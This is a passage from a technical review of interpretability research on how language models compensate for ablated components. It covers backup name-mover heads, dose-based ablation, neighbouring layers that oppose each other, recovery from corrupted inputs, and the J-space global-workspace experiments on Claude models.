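Reduced suppression does not fully explain how the backup name movers compensate, since half of them copy the right name much as the name movers do. McGrath and colleagues left open what in the residual stream triggers such heads to compensate. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, a head does so when the residual stream indicates that its task is still incomplete.

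Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then running the head again. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token, in proportion to how much of their output was added. A head in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium showed this clearly. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two. A head that contributes less when its own output is added would contribute more if an earlier head that normally writes something similar were removed.

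They also gave the backup name movers, which sit in later layers, the residual stream that the name movers read. The backups then began to copy names, so something written to the stream in between normally suppresses them. The name movers' output is the obvious candidate, but the swap also removes the effect of every other head and MLP layer in between, so the experiment doesn't identify which component is responsible.

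## Whether compensation is already at work in the undamaged model

In GPT-2 Small, something that earlier components write to the residual stream normally keeps the backup name movers from copying names. This suppression could be all or nothing, leaving the backups inactive until the name movers fail. It could also be graded, so that the backups contribute slightly less on any prompt where the name movers contribute slightly more. Ablation would then be an extreme case of a relationship already present in the undamaged model.

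A plain ablation isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because it compares the model only with and without the component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu changed a signal in steps and measured the response at each one.

### An ablation as a point on a line

Most of Ahmad and colleagues' experiments concern true-or-false verdicts, which depend largely on one or two neurons in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). The statements come in pairs that differ only in the claimed fact, such as "Honus Wagner played baseball" and "Honus Wagner played basketball". When the researchers replaced these neurons' activity with their activity on the partner statement, the right verdict's lead over the wrong one shrank by 53 to 57%. Removing the neurons' signal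 would probably shrink the lead less, because the swapped activity pushes towards the wrong verdict. After the swap, the models still favoured the right verdict on average.

The normal run and the swap are two points on a line. Suppose a neuron has activity $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner. At dose $\lambda$, the experimenter sets the activity to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

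A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. At 0, the neuron is halfway between these values and no longer distinguishes the two statements. The part of its activation common to both statements is the same at every dose.

Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose of any ablation that sets the neuron to a value $v$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

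The table applies this to an invented neuron with an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner.

| Activity set by the experimenter | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Setting this neuron to zero more than reverses its signal on the true statement but doubles it on the false one. An experimenter who treated both as removals would average two opposite interventions.

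Mean ablation does better on average because the mean over equal numbers of true and false statements lies near the midpoint of a typical pair. But the formula divides by the difference between the two activities, so a pair with nearly equal activities gets a large dose. For example, if the activities are 2.6 and 2.4 and the batch average is 2, mean ablation gives the first statement a dose of −5. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement.

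Earlier experiments did not control the dose. If each replacement is a different dose, that could explain part of the variation between replacements and between tokens, but nobody knows how much.

### The response at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues measured a later component's contribution at a given dose by replacing its activity with its activity on the partner statement and recording how far the right verdict's lead fell. A contribution is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it works against that verdict. Everything after the component can respond to the replacement, so the measure also works for components in the middle of a model, where direct effects reveal little.

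Between +1 and −1, the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The baseline, $\text{own}_r$, is the contribution at a neutral dose, and the slope, $\gamma_r$, measures how much the contribution depends on the earlier signal. A component with a positive slope is a relay, while one with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the signal rises.

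A late neuron in Mistral, for example, has a baseline of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the undamaged model it contributes −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 at a neutral dose and about 0 at full reversal. This behavior doesn't require the neuron to carry its own information about the statement. If a neuron always subtracts a fixed fraction of an earlier signal, reversing that signal makes the neuron subtract from the wrong verdict, which helps the right one.

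Of the 81 later components in the study, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had no detectable slope, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then took measurements at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

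If compensation switched on only after damage, the component's contribution would stay flat while the signal was near its normal strength, then change abruptly once the signal fell below some level. When the contribution changes linearly with the signal, the first small reduction has as much effect as any later reduction of the same size, so the component must already be responding to the signal at its normal strength.

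The models' weights provide some further support. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the verdict neurons write to the residual stream with the directions that each later component reads. The better the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. So one can partly predict, without damaging the model, which components will respond most. However, the match predicts a component's contribution in the undamaged model about equally well, and it doesn't predict the slope's sign.

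The straight line is only an approximation. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at the half doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, so the true responses curve slightly. Most of them flatten out beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows the response is smooth but doesn't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves.

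Smoothness rules out a switch that turns on at the same dose for every statement. It is weaker evidence against a switch that turns on at different doses for different statements, because each measurement is an average over 478 to 598 pairs. That average would change gradually even if the switch were abrupt for each pair. Ignition, the sudden rise that workspace theory predicts, would show up in the spread of individual runs, which an average can hide.

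The experiments also changed the neurons' signal in only one direction. The smallest change took it a quarter of the way to full reversal, and no run made it stronger than usual. If compensation is already at work in the undamaged model, it should counteract a strengthened signal more than it does the normal one.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests its four larger models on one task at one answer position. It also selects only components whose most strongly raised or lowered tokens include words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The results also do not establish how much of the total compensation comes from counterweights. When the verdict neurons were fully reversed, one Gemma neuron restored 17% of the lost lead on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, overriding a featured counterweight removed only 1.7% of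 the remaining lead on true statements.

### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

A component that follows such a line can also seem dormant. Another Mistral neuron has a baseline of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. According to the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the undamaged model, 0.095 at a neutral dose, and 0.19 at full reversal. It seems inactive in the undamaged model because its positive baseline and negative response happen to cancel at the normal dose, but in an ordinary ablation study it would look like a backup that starts to work when needed.

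Ahmad and colleagues claim that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small are counterweights too. They returned to the task in which the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", and paired each sentence with a copy that had the two names swapped. They then dosed two of the three name movers, both in layer 9, and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. The table lists the heads' roles as given in the study.

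| Head | Role | Slope | Reliably different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
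| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Five of the seven backup heads count as counterweights, and so does the third name mover, L10H0, which normally does the task itself. If an ordinary name mover and a backup respond to the earlier heads in the same way, "backup" may mostly describe heads that contribute little when the others are present, rather than a special type of head.

In measurements by Gong and colleagues, the documented backup heads already supplied about a fifth of the undamaged model's margin, and their output grew steadily as the name movers weakened. These results don't fit the view that backup heads are completely dormant, doing nothing measurable until the name movers are gone.

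But the slopes in the table are small for heads that are supposed to restore the answer. Taking the two name movers from normal to neutral would raise the five backups' total contribution by about 0.31. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the documented backups' contribution rose by 1.11. The experiments measure contributions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the dose leaves out something the backups respond to.

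One candidate is the part of the name movers' output that doesn't depend on which name is correct. At a dose of +1 the name movers write "Mary", at −1 they write "John", and at 0 they write a blend of the two, so they supply a name at every dose. If the backups respond mainly to whether any name is present, changing the dose would hardly affect them, but deleting the name movers would affect them strongly.

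Gong and colleagues' scaling experiment reduced the whole output in steps, but the reported response is the size of the backups' output, which grew by only about 4% per step. The backups' contribution to the margin roughly tripled after full removal, so most of that change must be in what they write rather than how much, and it could still have a threshold. Plotting their contribution to the margin at each step would test for one better than either study does.

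The claim is strongest for L10H7, the copy-suppression head. Its slope is seven times that of the steepest backup, which fits the earlier finding that it suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict. L11H10, the other negative name mover, at first seemed to be an exception because its response curved. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it received the name movers' signal largely through L10H7, which was changing at the same time. When they dosed L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. L10H7 had been masking L11H10's response, so a head's slope depends on which other heads are free to respond.

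### The iterative inference hypothesis

A negative slope describes how a head responds to earlier heads but doesn't explain why training would produce such a head. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the reason is that later heads do whatever work earlier ones have left undone. For the name task, Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and probably also writes a signal that the copying is done, so later heads with the same ability contribute little unless that first head is missing.

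Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also copy names in general text, on unaltered prompts. This is hard to explain if their only function is to compensate for missing heads, but expected if they are ordinary name movers that usually contribute less than the main ones.

Studies that translate the residual stream into token predictions at each layer also support the hypothesis, because the right answer typically builds up over many layers. So do what Rushing and Nanda call self-repressing heads, which contribute less to the correct token when they read their own output. The slope is again negative, with the head's own output as the dose, as it would be if that output signaled that the job was done. Yet other heads contributed more in the same test, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

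Rushing and Nanda cite as evidence against the hypothesis the previous-token and induction heads that seem to go unrepaired, and complex circuits that other layers can't easily duplicate. Their example of such a circuit is the S-inhibition heads in the name task, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They suggest that some tasks are so basic that a model has dedicated heads for them, and that others are too complex or resource-intensive for several heads to duplicate.

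Both explanations are plausible, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because any unrepaired head could count as too basic or too complex. The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers said in advance which tasks several layers should share. To distinguish it from a fixed link between particular heads, an experimenter could delete the name movers and raise the score of "Mary" by adding a vector unlike their usual output. The backups should stay inactive if they respond to the remaining error, but copy the name anyway if they depend on the name movers' particular output.

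### Layers that cancel their neighbours

Researchers can also look for opposing components in an undamaged model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Oskin's 2026 analysis of 18 models, in which the total push against the predicted token was a median of seven times the total push towards it. Much of this opposition in normal runs could come from components that counterbalance others. But a component can lower a token's logit without responding to whatever raised it, so a large opposing total doesn't establish that removing one side would weaken the other.

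*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what whole layers add to the residual stream, using the cosine similarity between their outputs at about 100,000 token positions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it. The average similarity was about −0.2, and some neighbouring pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

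If two outputs have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. That is much larger than chance would typically produce in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Patrawala and colleagues also compared unrelated outputs from the same layers, because those layers might favour certain directions. A typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the average for those pairs.

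The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through pretraining. By 21% it had appeared in the middle layers, and then it grew stronger and spread. It is also more frequent at some tokens than at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 neighbouring pairs opposed each other at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Counts were also high at numbers, dates and punctuation, and rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that the opposition helps with tokens whose meaning depends heavily on context.

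Two layers might oppose each other because both respond to something earlier, in which case changing one would not affect the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output, as the second layer received it, from zero to twice its normal strength. The opposition grew roughly in proportion. The study of true and false statements lacked a measurement covering signals both weaker and stronger than normal, so this near-linear response is better evidence that a layer already reacts to its neighbour in an ordinary run.

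When the first layer's output was removed entirely, the similarity became positive in some cases, meaning that the second layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing output. This effect was strongest in early layers. If the second layer had only stopped cancelling, the similarity should have been near zero, so the positive value suggests that it replaced some of what was lost. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such extreme scaling puts the model in states that don't occur in training, and that a separate self-repair mechanism may be responsible.

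They also examined whether the second layer shrinks everything the first one wrote or only parts of it. They used a matrix to approximate the second layer's response to small changes in its input, and looked at the directions that made up most of the first layer's output. In the opposing pairs, the responses clustered around −1, where the second layer cancels a change completely, and +0.5, where it adds half as much again. The second layer in these pairs therefore removes some parts of the first layer's output and strengthens others. In pairs without opposition, most responses were close to 0.

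Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which has gathered more context through attention, removes those that don't fit. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They say they did not explicitly test this. The measurements show that a layer cancels certain directions, but not that those directions contain rejected candidates. Researchers would still have to identify what the cancelled directions represent and check whether it was wrong for the text.

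The layer-swapping experiments of Lad and colleagues fit poorly with a strict version of propose-and-reject. If a layer has to reject bad proposals from the layer before it, swapping the two should leave those proposals in the residual stream. Yet such swaps did little harm in the middle of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which are related to models in which neighbouring layers oppose each other. A later layer may remove the remaining proposals, or they may hardly affect the next token.

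GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the opposition between neighbours. GPT-2 Small nevertheless has backup heads, so self-repair doesn't depend on this kind of correction. Neighbouring layers oppose each other mainly in the first two thirds of a model, whereas most known compensating components are in the last layers, though this may partly be because researchers look where direct effects are easiest to measure. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why these models lack the opposition, since the designs of both families include it. If so, dropout discourages one form of compensation, although researchers once suspected that it produced another, the backup heads. But two families are too few to separate the effect of dropout from the effects of other features that distinguish these models.

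### Recovery from damaged inputs

Experiments that scale or replace a signal still alter the model's internal state. A damaged input, such as a misspelled name, disturbs the computation but leaves every component intact, and it can occur in normal use. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models handle such inputs. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences, and then tested them with some of the numbers corrupted. The larger model still got half of the answers right when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

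Garg and Beck traced the recovery by running a corrupted sequence and restoring the clean activity at selected positions. In the first of the larger model's ten layers, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring the intact positions had more effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions in ordinary language. In the small models, switching off some or all of the eight heads in any one layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so recovery did not depend on any single layer's heads.

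Garg and Beck moved the model's internal state from its clean value towards its corrupted value and compared the change in the logit with a straight-line prediction. For the first quarter of the way, the prediction was close both for cases that recovered and for cases that failed. At the corrupted state, the error was about eight times as large in the failed cases. Additional training on moderately corrupted sequences brought the response closer to a straight line, and the model then tolerated 90% corruption at the same accuracy. The counterweights also responded almost linearly near the normal state. Further out, their response flattened, but this was not a sign of failure.

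Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted inputs as related to but distinct from self-repair. A damaged sequence of even numbers still contains many intact examples of the rule. A model can find the next number from those examples without one component compensating for another, so much of the recovery may come from redundancy in the input.

Damaged inputs could still help explain why models can compensate even though they never lose a layer in normal use. A misspelt name might weaken the signal from the name movers, and any head that adjusts to the strength of that signal would then contribute more. Researchers could check this in GPT-2 Small by measuring the known backup heads on sentences with misspelt names, without ablating anything.

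## What experiments aimed at a workspace have found

Studies of self-repair remove or alter a component and measure what changes. Researchers looking for a workspace can instead start with what a model can report and ask how the model represents it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and identified the J-space. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

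### The Jacobian lens

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. More activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at the current position or later in the text. To find the directions, they measured how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the stream at the end of the model, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

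$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

If $w_y$ is the output direction for token $y$, the corresponding direction at layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell^{\top} w_y$. A component's direct effect covers only the path straight to the output, but the average $J_\ell$ also includes the usual response of all the later layers, so content that those layers normally cancel scores low.

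The averaging matters because a vector may promote "baseball" in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence. Averaging over many texts leaves a general tendency to produce the word when it is relevant.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the token directions together span the whole stream, and the J-space can't be a separate part of it. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, using only positive weights. Any state of the stream is then the sum of the nearest such vector and a remainder.

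### Where the J-space lies and how much it holds

The J-space behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. In this range, the same abstract words tend to stay at the top of the lens's list over several neighbouring positions. In earlier layers the lens returns mostly noise, and in later layers it returns the model's next token. These measurements all depend on the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues allow that early layers may hold reportable content that the lens can't detect.

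In measurements of capacity, a median of about 25 directions in the workspace layers improved the reconstruction of the residual stream by more than random directions did. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

The 25 active directions may represent fewer than 25 separate contents. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens returned "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few items.

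Commenting on an early draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 was far above the usual estimate for human working memory, and suspected that many of the words were facets of one idea. After seeing the list results, they describe the contents as a small number of coherent ideas. They had also asked whether two contents would interfere with each other, as the theory predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the workspace's capacity by asking the model to copy a sentence while keeping two things in mind. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, hardly interfered with each other. When one was present, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that took the two from separate prompts. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the overlap was 9%, compared with 29% in the control, and the result of the calculation appeared in 72% of trials, down from 95%. Capacity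 therefore seems to limit calculation more than it limits holding concepts. This mixed result gives some support to Chandaria and colleagues' view that there is better evidence for a privileged set of representations than for a single unified stream.

### Report, control, reasoning and broadcast

Most of the experiments swap one concept for another and look at the output, because reading a word from the J-space doesn't establish that the model uses it. If the stream has a strength of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

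- **Report.** The model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and exchanging it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".
- **Control.** Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model had "orange" in its J-space. Telling it to ignore a topic produced less of that topic than telling it to concentrate, but more than not mentioning it at all.
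- **Reasoning.** Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. With "spider" exchanged for "ant", it answered 6. Over 50 questions of this two-step kind, the exchange produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.
- **Broadcast.** Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words.

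The failures with number words may occur because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open.

Another experiment separates content that is only readable from content the model depends on. The model was given a Spanish passage, and the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it processed the question that followed. It answered French when asked for the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Only the answers to the two questions about the language depended on the word "Spanish", although it had been about equally readable in all four tasks. The pattern held across eight passages, a small sample.

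### Does the same content get through elsewhere?

The strongest evidence that content has to pass through the J-space comes from experiments by Gurnee and colleagues. They derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, by comparing the model's activity on prompts about different concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance for the concepts in the report task, and 10 to 15% for the hidden steps in the two-step questions.

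| What they exchanged | New concept among the top five reports | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, they held the relevant J-space directions at their values from the undamaged run, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept there. This removed most of the remainder's effect. Later layers had evidently been reading the concept from outside the J-space and writing it into that space, and the model used it only once it was there.

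This directly checks for routes around the channel, which studies that only remove components do not do. For two-step questions, 6% of trials still followed the remainder, so either the barrier was not quite complete or the lens missed some of the directions the model uses.

The comparison in the report task also has a weakness, because the experimenters gave the two parts equal strength. Normally, a part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length. Matching their strengths shows which part has more effect for its size, but not how much each one normally contributes.

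### Suppressing the whole format

To see what the model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-space directions at each position and removed the stream's component along each one. For a direction $v$, this replaces $h$ with

$$h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v.$$

They did this throughout a band of layers, with light, medium and heavy versions that covered different ranges.

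An invented example shows how this differs from removing a head. Suppose three heads write "spider" into the stream with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If an experimenter removes the strongest head and a backup responds by adding 2, later layers still receive 5 of the original 6. If the experimenter removes the "spider" direction instead, later layers receive nothing along it, whichever heads wrote it. If a backup writes "spider" again in a later layer, the next removal deletes that contribution too, as long as the direction is again among the ten most active. Removing the direction therefore tests whether the model depends on the format, which is one of the three things "bottleneck" can mean, whereas removing a head tests only whether it depends on that head.

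Heavy suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less. Where they changed, the model wrote fluent but generic text that no longer reflected details it had inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist. The table sorts tasks from a larger set by how well Sonnet 4.5 performed under suppression.

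| Little affected, even by heavy suppression | Reduced to well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Judging sentiment | Summarizing and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | Completing analogies and decoding a simple cipher |
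| Picking the odd one out | Writing a sonnet |

The model's performance on school mathematics problems held up far better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps do work that the J-space would otherwise do. If so, the model can bypass the J-space by writing text, though this is slow and carries only one token at a time.

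For comparison, they also removed random directions over the medium band. A separate experiment used stricter controls, comparing suppression with other disturbances of the same size at the same layers. When the model described its own stream of consciousness, suppression made its language flat and mechanical, while the other disturbances left it nearly unchanged. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the loss, at least in that experiment. Suppression also flattened the model's descriptions of another person's experience.

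The battery measured task scores rather than how each later component responded. Under heavy suppression, nothing made up for the loss on the two-step questions. For the tasks the model could still do, the scores don't show whether it never needed the J-space or whether its later layers switched to another copy of the information.

A smaller test gave hints of such switching. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implied "France". When they removed the direction for the implied concept from only the early workspace layers, the model could still name the concept about as well as before. But when it had to name something else of the same kind, it gave the implied concept about five times as often as before. Removing the direction from the late workspace layers made the model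 less likely to name the concept at all. After the early removal, later layers must have recovered "France", presumably from the rest of the stream. This recovery was enough for naming the country, but avoiding it depended on having it in the J-space earlier.

### Do simple answers need the J-space?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists speaking fluently and recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The evidence is good for fluent speech, and comes from the Spanish passages and from the character count that models use to place line breaks. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties in the J-space didn't move the line break, but it changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when someone asked for the count. The pattern held across 11 passages.

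The evidence on simple facts conflicts. Performance on multiple-choice questions held up under suppression, but performance on trivia questions without options did not, although both test knowledge. The capital of France is a simple fact, yet exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answer to match. Perhaps recall normally uses the country in the J-space and falls back on another copy when that one is missing, which would be a standby bypass. The published experiments don't test this, because none compares removing a concept with exchanging it on the same simple questions.

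The suppression experiment also can't show that a model can produce an answer without that answer's own J-space direction. To avoid suppressing words the model was about to say, Gurnee and colleagues spared the ten most likely tokens in the undamaged run. With "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they would have left "baseball" untouched. If the model still gave that answer, it would show only that the answer didn't need the contents they did suppress. The procedure also removes only ten directions at a time from a space that typically has about 25 active, so Anthropic goes too far in describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

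The definition of "automatic" is another problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the finding that automatic tasks survive suppression true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. Predicting this before running the experiment would be a much better test of the workspace account.

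### Ignition and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a landmark for consciousness research, but they first objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition, the abrupt entry of contents that their theory requires. They proposed presenting a stimulus at a range of strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on at a threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran a version of this test by replacing the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' encodings, in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's state at that position changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it was close to the state for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. With the most ambiguous blend, the states in the middle layers fell into two groups across prompts, with few in between.

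The abrupt change occurs where the lens had placed the start of the workspace, and this result doesn't depend on the lens. But the part of the stream outside the J-space also became two-valued, though somewhat later and less sharply. The model therefore settles on one reading of a word throughout its representation of it. This is weaker than ignition in the brain, where the winning content spreads through the workspace and suppresses competing content. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the new results point to a system of limited capacity, but say it's unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

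A deeper difference is that a transformer has no recurrence within a single pass. In the brain, loops between areas keep a content active and strengthen it in the circuits that first detected it. Dehaene and Naccache mention that successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in mental arithmetic, and that each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, both of which may reduce the gap.

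The difference also affects repair. A feedback loop could restore faded content for every area that uses it. In a transformer, a later component can restore lost content only for the layers above it, so components that have already run cannot use it. That fits the sentences about France, where the model recovered the country in time to name it but too late to avoid it.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture of global workspace theory. They found no clearly separate modules outside the J-space, and they haven't identified what determines which contents enter it. A bottleneck in the GWT-2 sense needs both a small store and a selection mechanism, and so far they have much better evidence for the store.

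### A test for who does the computing

An intervention on a suspected workspace in a pretrained model always leaves other pathways open. He and Wu avoid this problem in their small networks, where they know every route between the modules. When they switch off the workspace, they can prove that an answer depends only on the question and the answering module's own records.

They also argue that accuracy and ablation can't show which module did the computing. In the football question, the message might contain the holder's name, which the second module looks up, or it might already contain the finished answer. Cutting the channel ruins the answer in both cases, but their swap test, which has three possible answers, distinguishes the two cases.

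They checked the test on four reference networks, two of each design, and it was correct in all 1,024 cases for each. In their four main models, which have no second route, the swap produced the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Two other models differed only in their training data. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same result for both, but the three-answer test showed that one passed answers on and the other combined the message with its own records.

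He and Wu then found that the message works by changing what the answering module looks up in its records. Keeping the swapped message but restoring the module's search from before the swap undid the effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing only the changed search, with the original message, reproduced the effect in 2,047.

One experiment on Claude has nearly the same form. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the J-space held 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues replaced either the 21 or the 42 with 63.

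| Number replaced by 63 | Answer if ignored | Answer if passed on | Answer if used in the remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 49 | 63 | 133 |
| 42 | 49 | 63 | 70 |

The model's top answers became 133 and 70, so later layers used the swapped-in number. The calculation also relied heavily on the rest of the stream. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space and wrote only the result into it. This is a single example, but it provides evidence that suppression alone can't.

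### Many writers to one format

The components that write to the J-space may be interchangeable, even if the model can't do without the J-space itself. The best evidence comes from attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues simultaneously removed the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that did this most strongly and faithfully. Even in the worst-affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest J-space words remained, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Most of the content could therefore reach the J-space without these heads.

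But not every use of the J-space was so well protected. In another task, the experimenters injected a concept into the J-space while the model read a question, and the model later had to say what it had detected. Removing the copying heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did no harm. The model can't easily replace this small group of heads when it has to fetch content from an earlier position. So a particular task can depend on a few components even when many others write to the J-space.

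These experiments don't measure self-repair. Gurnee and colleagues would have needed to compare the removed heads' direct contribution with the resulting loss, and to check whether other heads wrote more after the removal. The 67% that remained may have come from heads that were already writing the same words before the removal.

Existing tools are enough for a proper measurement. An experimenter could remove the heads that write "spider" in the question about legs and record whether later components restore it in the J-space, then repeat the removal while holding the "spider" direction at its reduced level. If the answer recovered only when the direction was not held down, the repair would pass through the J-space, and self-repair would be compatible with a single bottleneck there. If the answer recovered in both cases, the model would have a working route around the J-space.

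## Whether compensation is a form of competition

In GPT-2 Small, the backup name movers contribute much more when the main name movers are removed. This looks like what physiologists call release from inhibition, in which a weaker process becomes active once a stronger one stops suppressing it. Workspace theory depends on this kind of inhibition because contents must compete to enter the workspace. If compensation is a form of that competition, self-repair would be evidence for a workspace rather than against one.

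Two other mechanisms can also be seen as competition. Normalization scales the residual stream to a fixed size before a layer reads it, so when one feature grows, the others shrink. And if the propose-and-reject account is right, each layer removes some of the features the previous layer wrote and strengthens others, which resembles selection.

Competition here could mean two things. The name movers and their backups may compete over which of them writes "Mary", or "Mary" and "John" may compete over which name the model outputs. Workspace theory is about competition between contents, such as the two names, rather than between components that write the same name.

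### What workspace theory means by competition

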